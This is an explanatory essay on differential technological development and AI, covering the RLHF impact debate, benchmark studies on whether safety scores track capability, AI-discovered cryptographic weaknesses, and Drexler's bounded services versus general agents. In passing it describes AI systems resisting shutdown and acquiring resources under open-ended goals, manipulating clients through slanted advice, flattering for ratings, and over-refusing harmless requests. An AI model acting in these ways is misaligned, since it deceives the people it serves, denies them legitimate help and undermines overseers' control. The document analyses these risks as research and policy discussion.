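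How much risk people should accept also depends on what they gain. Clancy's *When technology goes bad* describes a scenario from the economist Jones in which AI raises yearly growth in income per person from 2% to 10%, but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After ten years, people would be about 2.6 times as rich instead of 1.2 times, but there would be a nearly 10% chance that everyone had died. People would be more likely to refuse this trade if extra income quickly lost its value to them as they got richer.

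Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk with separate policies, just as a government can cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. A supporter of DTD could accept most of this. The model supports not slowing science as a whole, but even if the model is right, a funder can do more for safety by speeding up a particular defensive technology, if it can identify one.

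### Disagreement over what counts as a defence

Nielsen doubts that funders can reliably recognise a defensive technology. He finds that thoughtful, well-informed people often disagree about whether a given technology is "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive.

One of his cases is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States in the 1980s. Many analysts thought the shield would make nuclear war more likely, even though it sounds purely defensive, because each superpower refrained from attacking partly out of fear of retaliation. If the Soviet Union had 1,000 warheads and the shield could stop 90% of them, a full Soviet attack would still land 100 warheads on American cities. But if the United States struck first and destroyed 900 of the warheads on the ground, only ten of the remaining 100 would get through. The shield would therefore be most useful to a country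 that attacked first, and Soviet leaders who realised this might have acted rashly. People could agree on how many missiles the shield would stop and still disagree about whether it would make war more likely.

Nielsen also discusses brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a computer. Some people call them defensive because they might strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future superintelligent AI. Others worry that companies or governments could use them to influence or even control what people think. Nielsen believes much depends on developers' early choices, such as who owns the system, how secure it is and whether there are open-source versions.

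The two cases call for different remedies. "Brain-computer interface" refers to a mechanism, and two devices with the same mechanism could have opposite effects. A funder can therefore judge particular designs, for example by supporting only interfaces that no outsider can control. The missile shield's effect depended on what the other superpower believed and how it would respond, so more detail about the design would not have settled the argument over it.

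Sandberg replies that unreliable judgement can still be useful. Solar power fairly obviously does more good than harm, and a new long-lived poison does the reverse. Sandberg also thinks people disagree less about what makes things safer than about whether a technology is good overall. Nielsen agrees that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. But he thinks DTD is meant to judge the long-run effects of new technologies, where clear cases are much less common.

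In Nielsen's account, markets improve safety when customers can see a danger and bear it themselves. After three crashes in the first year of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to make safer planes. Markets do much less about harms that are delayed, hard to measure or spread over many people, so deliberate DTD could add most there. But those harms also make a technology hard to classify.

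### More technology as the cure

Nielsen's second objection is that DTD assumes "the cure for technology is more technology". Even a development that helps attack and defence equally gives more power to the people who understand and build technology, and less to everyone else. Nielsen writes that in this respect, supporters of DTD are very similar to people who want technology to advance with almost no limits.

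In principle, DTD is broader than this. Its definition includes slowing dangerous technologies, and Bostrom also recommends peace, international cooperation and support for democracy. Muehlhauser, Salamon and Tomasik add philosophy and institutions. Sandbrink and colleagues see some merit in defining technology to include methods and the design of institutions, though that definition would cover almost any deliberate activity.

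In practice, Nielsen has a point. Sandberg concentrates on speeding up protection, partly because it wins political support more easily. Researchers fight cuts to their field, but new money for protective work generates excitement. The later "defensive acceleration" movement has a similar emphasis. A funder who only speeds up protection may neglect a cheap restriction that would have reduced the risk more.

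Nielsen keeps the idea of differential technological development, but recommends that people regularly reassess whether a line of work still counts as protective and get independent judgements from people with different backgrounds. He also suggests trying prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and studying which past technologies had surprising effects.

In the invented case, a funder might support a project meant to bring the defence forward by three years. If the funder has judged the project correctly, the total risk falls from 18.5% to 5%. If not, the project instead brings the danger forward by three years, which exposes the world for seven years and raises the risk to about 30%. The project still lowers the risk on average as long as the chance of a mistake is below about 54%. Funding it can therefore be better than staying out even when experts disagree a great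 deal, at least when a mistake would raise the risk about as much as a success would lower it.

If independent reviewers examined the project every year and always recognised a mistake in time to limit the damage to one year, a mistake would leave five exposed years and a risk of about 23%. Funding would then remain worthwhile even if the funder were wrong up to about 77% of the time. Real reviewers would miss some mistakes and stop some good projects. They also cannot undo the publication of a dangerous method, so review is most valuable before the project starts when the work could reveal one, as research on how viruses evade vaccines could.

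## Can AI research be sorted into risk-reducing and risk-increasing work?

Differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, is hard to practise when one training run produces both protective and dangerous capabilities. A funder can choose to pay for a vaccine, but a company that makes an AI model better at repairing software usually makes it better at breaking into software too, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The model probably also gets better at unrelated tasks such as bookkeeping.

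Sorting AI research into risk-reducing and risk-increasing work is similar to dividing the cost of raising a sheep between its wool and its mutton. If a farmer spends $100 raising the sheep, no calculation can show how much of that went into the wool. Accountants call the stage at which such products become separate the split-off point. Until then, the farmer can only decide whether to keep sheep, but afterward she can treat the products differently, for example by selling the wool and giving the mutton away. A general-purpose model reaches its split-off point late, often when training is over and the company decides who may use the model and for what.

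The comparison isn't exact, because developers can train a model to refuse certain requests or try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Some research also improves a model's behaviour without making it noticeably more capable. People disagree about how much safety research fits this description, even after seeing its results.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known case is a method that researchers developed partly to make AI systems pursue the right goals, and that later helped to make chatbots popular. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. Their method repeats four steps:

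1. The system tries the task, and software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices.
4. The system practises behaviour that the reward model rates highly, which supplies new clips.

The reward model gives each clip a total reward, *r*. It predicts that the person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

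$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B has a reward of 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers the reward for clips like A and raises it for clips like B. The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time.

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work in their introduction. They worried that AI systems would pursue objectives different from people's own. They also noted that many useful tasks have no scoring rule, so a way to train systems without one would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. Both reasons were sound, and the same result served both. The method is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers later applied it to language models, with people comparing written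 answers instead of clips, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, still thinks the work did more good than harm. He argues that researchers make little progress on harder alignment problems until someone has built the simple solution and seen where it fails. A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and attributed at least half of this to human feedback.

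Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they began. Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but an increase of 2% to 5% seemed acceptable to him once he learned that the critic was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money aimed directly at AGI should speed it up more than other AI spending does.

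Christiano and the critic disagreed more about what would have happened without the method. Christiano thought that training on well-written example conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that someone would have adopted human feedback soon anyway. The critic pointed to "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a product that was commercially unviable because it lacked human feedback. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, and Sydney also differed from ChatGPT because it could search the web. The critic also doubted that OpenAI's other researchers were good evidence that the method was inevitable, since concern about safety had motivated some of them too. Teams with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence.

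Christiano conceded that researchers could perhaps have waited and lost little. He had expected more ambitious methods that build on human feedback, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger.

Neither side denies that human feedback makes models more useful to the people who use them. They disagree about timing and about who else would have done the work. A funder could therefore have read the 2017 paper closely and still not known whether the work would reduce or increase risk. Nielsen finds it plausible that some alignment and safety work has sped up progress toward superintelligence. AI companies often say they must build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen thinks they are right about their own systems, but that their progress also makes it easier for others to build capable,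 unaligned systems.

Agreeing on the number of weeks would not settle whether the method reduced risk, because that also depends on how much sooner it led to effective alignment methods, which is even harder to estimate.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

It is easier to find out whether the tests that researchers call safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety progress. To check how easily this could happen, they first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general capability.

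They collected the models' results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the results on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for one of the strongest.

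Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is about as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary mathematics test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

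| What a higher score is meant to show | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Fair decisions about loans, transplants and similar cases | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
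| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could have raised its scores on the first three in the table just by training a larger model, and truthfully reported the improvement. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind misused one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, by reporting it as a safety measure. The answers to that version's questions are in the text, and BBQ's creators included it as a comparison for the real test. Its scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

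The scoring rule can matter as much as the property being measured. Suppose that model A gets 90% of its answers right and always reports 90% confidence, while model B gets 60% right and always reports 60%. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and what happened, so lower is better. It is 0.09 for A and 0.24 for B. Model C gets 90% right but always reports 100% confidence. Its score is 0.10, much better than B's, even though it is overconfident. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of miscalibration alone.

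These correlations are weaker evidence about research than about benchmarks. They compare different models, whereas a safety team can try a new technique on one model and measure its effect while capability stays the same. Ren and colleagues accept that holding capability constant would help, but think researchers stop doing so once a score becomes popular. They are too harsh on "scalable oversight", which is research on how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. They judged it by models' scores on two difficult exams. Researchers use those exams as material for supervision experiments, so it is unsurprising that the raw scores track capability.

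A high correlation also doesn't mean that a property is unimportant. People benefit when models repeat fewer misconceptions, but if larger models will improve on this anyway, a safety researcher can probably do more good by working on something else. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. The WMDP figure mostly reflects that more capable models know more, including about weapons.

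Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why people label capability research as safety research: well-known safety researchers do it, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. In each case, people may have changed how they described the work without changing the work itself. The explanations are believable, but the paper doesn't measure how common each one is.

### Results from newer models

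All the models in *Safetywashing* are now obsolete. Later studies have confirmed that many safety labels are unreliable, though they don't agree that safety scores generally rise with capability.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability tests were negative. In one question from BBQ, a bias test, models read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in companies' recent model releases, so readers may mistake better reasoning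 for less bias.

Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a refusal score by making a model too cautious, which is a real change in behaviour but may not be an improvement.

Studies of what models do, as opposed to what they know, give mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, gave 21 models released in 2024 and 2025 a knowledge score. The score's correlation was 60% with success at ordinary tasks, 8% with resistance to jailbreaks and −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios. With about twice as many models, the last two figures became 34% and −16%, so the exact values are unreliable. Models from different companies also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices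 matter, though the study can't establish the cause.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general quality. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 lower for avoiding harm. In contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that models that followed instructions better in long computer tasks also tended to act more safely, although the comparison leaves out tasks that the models failed to carry out.

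These results may be compatible. Avoiding an accident in a long task takes planning, and better models plan better. Refusing to help a criminal depends more on what the developer trained the model to do. Research that makes a model generally more capable might therefore reduce accidents but do little about misuse, or make it worse, so even "safety" is too broad a category for sorting projects.

### Defensive acceleration and early access

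Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made protective technologies the goal of his programme, defensive acceleration. His 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* calls for heavy investment in defences against threats such as disease, cyberattacks and misinformation. He prefers defences that don't require everyone to trust a powerful central authority.

AI could contribute to both biodefence and tools for public reasoning, but in each area some protective uses are easier to separate from harmful ones than others. A sensor that detects viruses in sewage is useful to a city and almost useless to a terrorist, while a model that can design vaccines may also contain a good deal of information about how viruses escape them. The social network X has a system that adds a correction to a post only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and that rule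 would be hard to misuse. But a model that is good at persuading people to give up false beliefs could probably also persuade them to adopt new ones that are false.

In computer security, the same model often finds and exploits flaws, so companies have mostly tried to limit who can use it. Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026. It planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the model's strongest security abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

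The previous month, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), urged people to use the "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years. The warning is credible, but some signatories also build the models that will end this period of advantage for defenders.

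How much a head start helps depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose defenders get a model eight weeks before everyone else and need four weeks to find flaws in the software hospitals use and write fixes. After that, half of the hospitals still exposed install the fixes every four weeks. On the day of general release, half of all hospitals are still exposed. A 16-week head start would cut this to one in eight. But if another company releases an equally capable model in week ten, the longer head start ends then, with about 35% of hospitals exposed.

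Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they are pessimistic about defensive acceleration, mainly because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but someone has to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and persuade people to take it.

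A society that relies on defence also has to succeed in every field where one failure would be catastrophic. If there were five such fields and defence had an independent 90% chance of holding in each, it would have only a 59% chance of holding in all five. Spending more on one field, such as computer security, would do nothing for the other four. Better protection against human attackers also might not help much against a misaligned AI, a danger Barnett and Scher expect to remain if governments regulate only lightly.

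This is a strong argument against relying on defence alone, but a much weaker one against funding it. Most cyberattacks are not catastrophic, so a defence that stops nine in ten is well worth having. Barnett and Scher prefer an internationally coordinated halt, which they admit would be difficult to implement, and better defences would be useful while people tried to negotiate one. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security.

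### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message, is a good test of how to classify AI research, because attacking a cryptographic method can make people safer. Designers trust a method only after experts have tried hard to break it. A successful attack is helpful before anyone depends on the method, but harmful once many banks do.

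Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was just choosing replacements for its older cryptographic methods. The exception, he thought, would be if AI broke all the replacements as well.

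On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and several of the new standards use it. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The same model, working on the same kind of mathematics, had produced results for both attack and defence.

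The attack is a "quasi-polynomial" quantum algorithm, so its number of steps grows much more slowly with problem size than that of an exponential algorithm. For example, a problem of size 1,024 might take 2<sup>100</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>1,024</sup>, which would be an enormous improvement but still far too slow to use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of experts, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised people to continue moving to the new methods.

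Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods on which internet security now depends. These have no connection with the lattice papers, and they do not affect the new US standards. The companies had told the US government and did not publish their methods. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that moving their own systems to the new standards had been several years away, but that they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems first.

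| Discovery | What the developers disclosed | What would make people safer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | The attack | Repairing or dropping HAWK before anyone relies on it |
| Attack on simplified AES | The attack | Nothing urgent, since real systems use the full version |
| Four lattice papers | One attack and three results supporting security | Continuing to adopt the new standards while experts study the attack |
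| Weaknesses announced in December | That they exist, but not the methods | Replacing the affected cryptography everywhere |

Classifying the ability as risk-reducing or risk-increasing doesn't help much, because the same ability can do either. The skill that broke HAWK could help to find a weakness in a method that banks use, but a model that couldn't attack cryptography would be of little use for checking whether a new standard was safe. The December weaknesses had also existed all along, so an attacker might have found them first. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't justify giving everyone a model that can find them. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with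 new attacks on widely used cryptography.

A decision about disclosure is easier to classify, because it concerns a particular result at a particular time. Publishing the attack on HAWK warned designers and gave criminals almost nothing. Publishing a method that breaks cryptography in use would help attackers at once, while defenders might need years to replace the broken system. Announcing a result but withholding the details also has drawbacks, because other laboratories still learn that there is something to find and most experts can't check the claim. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, whereas subtler results may need a formal proof and experts who can confirm that it proves the right thing. Outsiders have to rely on governments to check the December findings. Britain's cybersecurity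 agency confirmed that they are new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026).

The danger remains until new standards are deployed, whatever anyone has published, and by then it may be too late to prevent some harm. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages. If so, new standards would not protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

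### Decisions people can still separate

Funders have to choose projects before they know the results, but they can ask whether next year's larger model would solve the problem anyway. A larger model would probably score higher on TruthfulQA without a dedicated project, but it might still agree with everything its users say, since in the 2024 evidence this problem grew worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly every new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and funders could make this a condition of their grants. Funders can also pay for work that involves no new model, such as helping hospitals install fixes.

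A company can decide access for each combination of model and user, so it can give a hospital's security team abilities that it withholds from the public. This works only while the company controls the model. Barnett and Scher expect that, by default, developers will openly release highly capable models. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back. A company could also choose the wrong defenders, for instance by favouring large customers over the small water companies that most need help.

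Developers who intend to publish everything can still choose the order. They can immediately publish a proof that a new standard is secure, and hold back an attack on the old one until people have replaced it. If they are unsure which kind of result they have, they should usually start with restricted access, because they can widen it later but can't withdraw a published method. However, defenders without early access then have to wait, and some of them may be the first to be attacked.

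Companies can also separate their internal uses of a model. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of computing time on an unreleased model. It could spend them looking for weaknesses in its customers' software, testing the model's alignment or building a more capable successor, and it could record how many hours went to each. If it described the model as a tool for defenders but spent 50 hours on defence and 900 on the successor, outsiders would learn more from that record than from the description.

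## Building services and tools instead of a general agent

Developers can restrict access to a general-purpose model, but they can also change what they build. Suppose a hospital wants to secure its computers. A developer could give a general agent the goal of keeping the network safe and leave it running for years. Or the developer could sell the hospital an AI service, a system that uses bounded time and resources to deliver a bounded result for a task. The hospital would submit a program, and the service would return a list of flaws and stop.

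In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI services could eventually do everything people hope to get from AGI. If so, nobody needs to build a single general agent, and progress toward one is the wrong measure for the field.

### How services could add up to general ability

Drexler starts with AI research itself, which consists of many separate jobs, such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and testing new models. The argument then has four steps:

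1. AI will gradually automate human work. AI research is human work, so researchers will automate it too, one task at a time. In 2019, software could already search for better neural network designs, although people had to define the range of designs to search.
2. Each automated task speeds up the development of services, and developers combine services into broader ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, has separate parts for vision, planning and speech.
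3. Developing services becomes a service too. AI systems interpret what a customer wants, suggest designs, build and test the product, and upgrade it once people are using it.
4. The whole collection can then meet almost any demand, either with an existing service or by producing a new one.

Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services" and treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. Suppose the hospital asks for a system that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and none exists. A development service questions the staff, trains a predictor on old records and tests it. The collection of services can now predict missed appointments, but no single system in it has become general, since the predictor can't build anything and the development service can't make the predictions itself.

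A manager who checked each system against a definition of AGI could keep recording that none had met it, even as the systems together took over one occupation after another. Someone who used Drexler's unit would record each new service and any drop in the time or money needed to develop the next one.

Drexler expects very rapid improvement to come from research as a whole, as better tools help people and machines make better tools, rather than from the often-imagined agent rewriting its own code. People could direct this research and watch for trouble without approving every step. Drexler warns that progress could be fast enough to bring familiar problems, such as criminal misuse and economic disruption, sooner than expected.

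### Which safety questions change

Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns open-ended goals. An agent with the goal of keeping a network safe forever has a reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help it succeed. Drexler's counterexample is a system that translates a text and then stops. It might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but acquiring more computers next year would not improve a translation it finishes today.

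Drexler adds that developers who optimise a system for quality and cost will penalise any effort that goes to other things. Well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a good argument against distractions that take a lot of effort, but it is weaker when they take little. For example, if customers gave higher ratings to slightly flattering translations, training on those ratings would encourage flattery.

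Engineering design is a harder case, because a good design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people, which are the abilities people fear in a dangerous agent. Drexler divides the work among several components. One turns a conversation with the client, including any sketches, into a rough description. Another turns the description into technical specifications. A third generates possible designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. People then compare the best designs and decide whether to build one. No component has the job of bringing about some state of the world, so the main safety concerns are whether the specifications omit something important and whether the people in charge understand what they are approving.

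An adviser could still get the result it wants by manipulating the client. Suppose a bridge design would be worth 10 to a town that builds it. The town has a 50% chance of accepting an honest description and a 90% chance of accepting one that plays down the risks. If developers train the adviser on the results of its advice, the honest description scores 5 on average and the slanted one scores 9. Drexler would instead score the result expected if the town accepts. Both descriptions then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by slanting its advice. But Drexler admits that companies competing for customers may prefer systems that give appealing advice over systems that give good advice.

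Drexler also expects services to create risks of their own. They could empower criminals, make products more addictive and help someone build a dangerous general agent. Several services working together might also unintentionally start to behave like an agent. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it. Part of the advantage of developing services first, as in differential technological development, is that strong security services could already exist when such agents arrive.

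### Russell's and Bengio's alternatives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would redefine the goal of the whole field. AI researchers have traditionally given a machine a fixed objective and measured progress by how well the machine pursued it. Russell objects that people can't write down everything they care about, so a more capable machine may do more damage with a flawed objective. He wants the field to aim for intelligence that is aligned with human values, and to treat alignment as part of the definition of success. He compares this to civil engineering, where keeping bridges from falling down is part of the job rather than a separate specialty.

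Russell's machines would be uncertain about what people want and would learn it from their behaviour, which gives the machines a reason to accept correction. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the machine proposes the plan first, and the owner blocks it whenever it is bad, the average rises to 8. The advantage disappears if the machine is certain about what its owner wants, or if the owner judges plans wrongly at least a third of the time.

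In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and several colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and a second would use them to answer questions, with probabilities to show how uncertain the answers were. Scientist AI could speed up research or check agents built by others. Before an agent ran a command on the hospital's network, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and other software would block the command if the estimate exceeded a limit.

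| Proposal | What to build | What counts as progress | What doesn't count by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Many bounded systems, including some that develop new ones | A new or better service, or a cheaper way to develop one | Putting existing abilities into a single agent |
| Russell's redefinition | Machines that are uncertain about what people want | Serving people's actual preferences better | More skill at pursuing a fixed objective |
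| Bengio's Scientist AI | A system that explains and predicts but doesn't act | Better theories and more accurate probabilities | Working alone for longer |

If a system went from finding 20 flaws to finding 60, Drexler would probably count that as progress. Russell would want to know whether it followed the hospital's wishes, such as not testing equipment that patients were using. Under Bengio's proposal, it would matter how accurately the system estimated the chance that each reported flaw was real. One system could do well by all three standards. Drexler also adopts Russell's suggestion that AI could learn what people approve of from the huge written record of their opinions.

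### Whether a tool would stay a tool

As early as 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had simply assumed that AGI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which uses Google Maps as its main example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's sense, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and explains the calculation, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate calculating an action from carrying it out, Karnofsky thought they could leave out the second step.

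He also answered several objections. A tool could help improve itself if the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. A tool that needed more data could recommend how to collect it. Anyone reckless enough to launch an agent in a race for power would probably ignore theories of safe agents anyway, so preventing such launches would require security measures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "just explain the plan" is much easier to say in English than to specify in a program. No system can examine every possible plan, so its recommendation depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. Explaining the plan is also difficult. A chess computer's reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may not be able to check the reasoning at all.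 Programmers could instruct the system to give people an accurate understanding, but it would then choose its words for their effect on someone's mind, which brings back the danger of manipulation. Yudkowsky did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer, but he thought that making one safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without a person's approval, as when a computer moves data around its memory. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described many times at work writing a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. Some of the results surprised the administrator even after long experience.

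Language models have since shown that both sides were partly right. A model that suggests a command is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and a programmer can keep it that way. But a short program that runs each suggested command and sends the result back to the model turns it into an agent. Suggesting a command and running it remained separable steps, as Karnofsky expected, but this also makes it easy for anyone with access to a model to add the second step.

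### Why competition favours agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will add that step because agents are more useful. A person who has to approve every decision soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If an AI takes one minute to prepare a decision and a person takes another minute to approve it, making the AI ten times faster reduces the total only from 120 seconds to 66, and even an instant AI would leave 60. Each improvement in the AI therefore makes removing the person look more attractive.

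People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later people picked from the computer's suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. A person who only approves an AI's decisions may lose the skill to spot a bad one.

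Gwern's second argument is that being able to act makes a system better at learning. Suppose one of the last 1,000 changes to a program introduced a fault. A system that tests the changes in a fixed order needs about 500 tests on average. If it can instead choose each test based on the previous result, it can halve the possibilities each time and needs only about ten. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent can learn when not to act.

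The argument about learning is much stronger against Karnofsky's tools than against Drexler's services, which include agents with stable, limited jobs. Choosing the next software test is a bounded task that such an agent could do. The argument about speed applies to both tools and services.

Drexler answers that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, where he expects AI to take control. Strategic decisions usually leave more time. A system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, and leaders have good reasons to keep their authority. They can also approve plans for very fast responses in advance, as in American nuclear strategy.

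This is plausible for decisions that people recognise as strategic, but many small decisions can add up to a large effect that nobody chose. Gwern's example is again Google Maps. Each driver is free to ignore its directions, but when enough drivers follow them, the directions change traffic across a whole city.

### General-purpose models

Drexler finished his report just before large language models changed how companies develop AI. The report seemed to imply that developers would train a separate system for each task, but they now train one general-purpose model at great expense and adapt it cheaply to many tasks. By 2023, readers were pointing out that he had missed this.

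Suppose 100 services would cost $100 million each to train separately, or $10 billion in total. If a developer can instead train a general-purpose model for $5 billion and adapt it to each service for $1 million, all 100 cost $5.1 billion. The first service then costs about $5 billion, but each later one adds only $1 million. AI may therefore spread through many occupations at once instead of one by one. Few companies can afford to train the general-purpose model, and any flaw in it can reappear in every service.

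This also weakens the case for Drexler's unit of progress. Counting services made sense when each one needed its own system. A company that can improve all its services by improving one model has good reason to track that model's general capability, even if it only ever sells bounded services.

Drexler replied in 2023 that general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill, since developers can use training and instructions to turn the same model into a translator or a programmer. He conceded that he had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. He also accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that fitting every ability into one agent would add needless complexity. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would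 be more valuable than an organised group of systems with the same abilities.

### Drexler's 2026 synthesis and current practice

In January 2026 Drexler summarised two years of essays in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Claude picked out the main ideas, and Drexler steered and edited the drafts. Its central claim is that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". People can copy a trained model into thousands of different roles without changing it. Animals evolved a drive to preserve themselves because those without one left no descendants, but developers select models for how well they perform tasks. Drexler accepts that a system with persistent, unlimited goals would probably seek resources and resist control, but he denies that high capability requires such goals.

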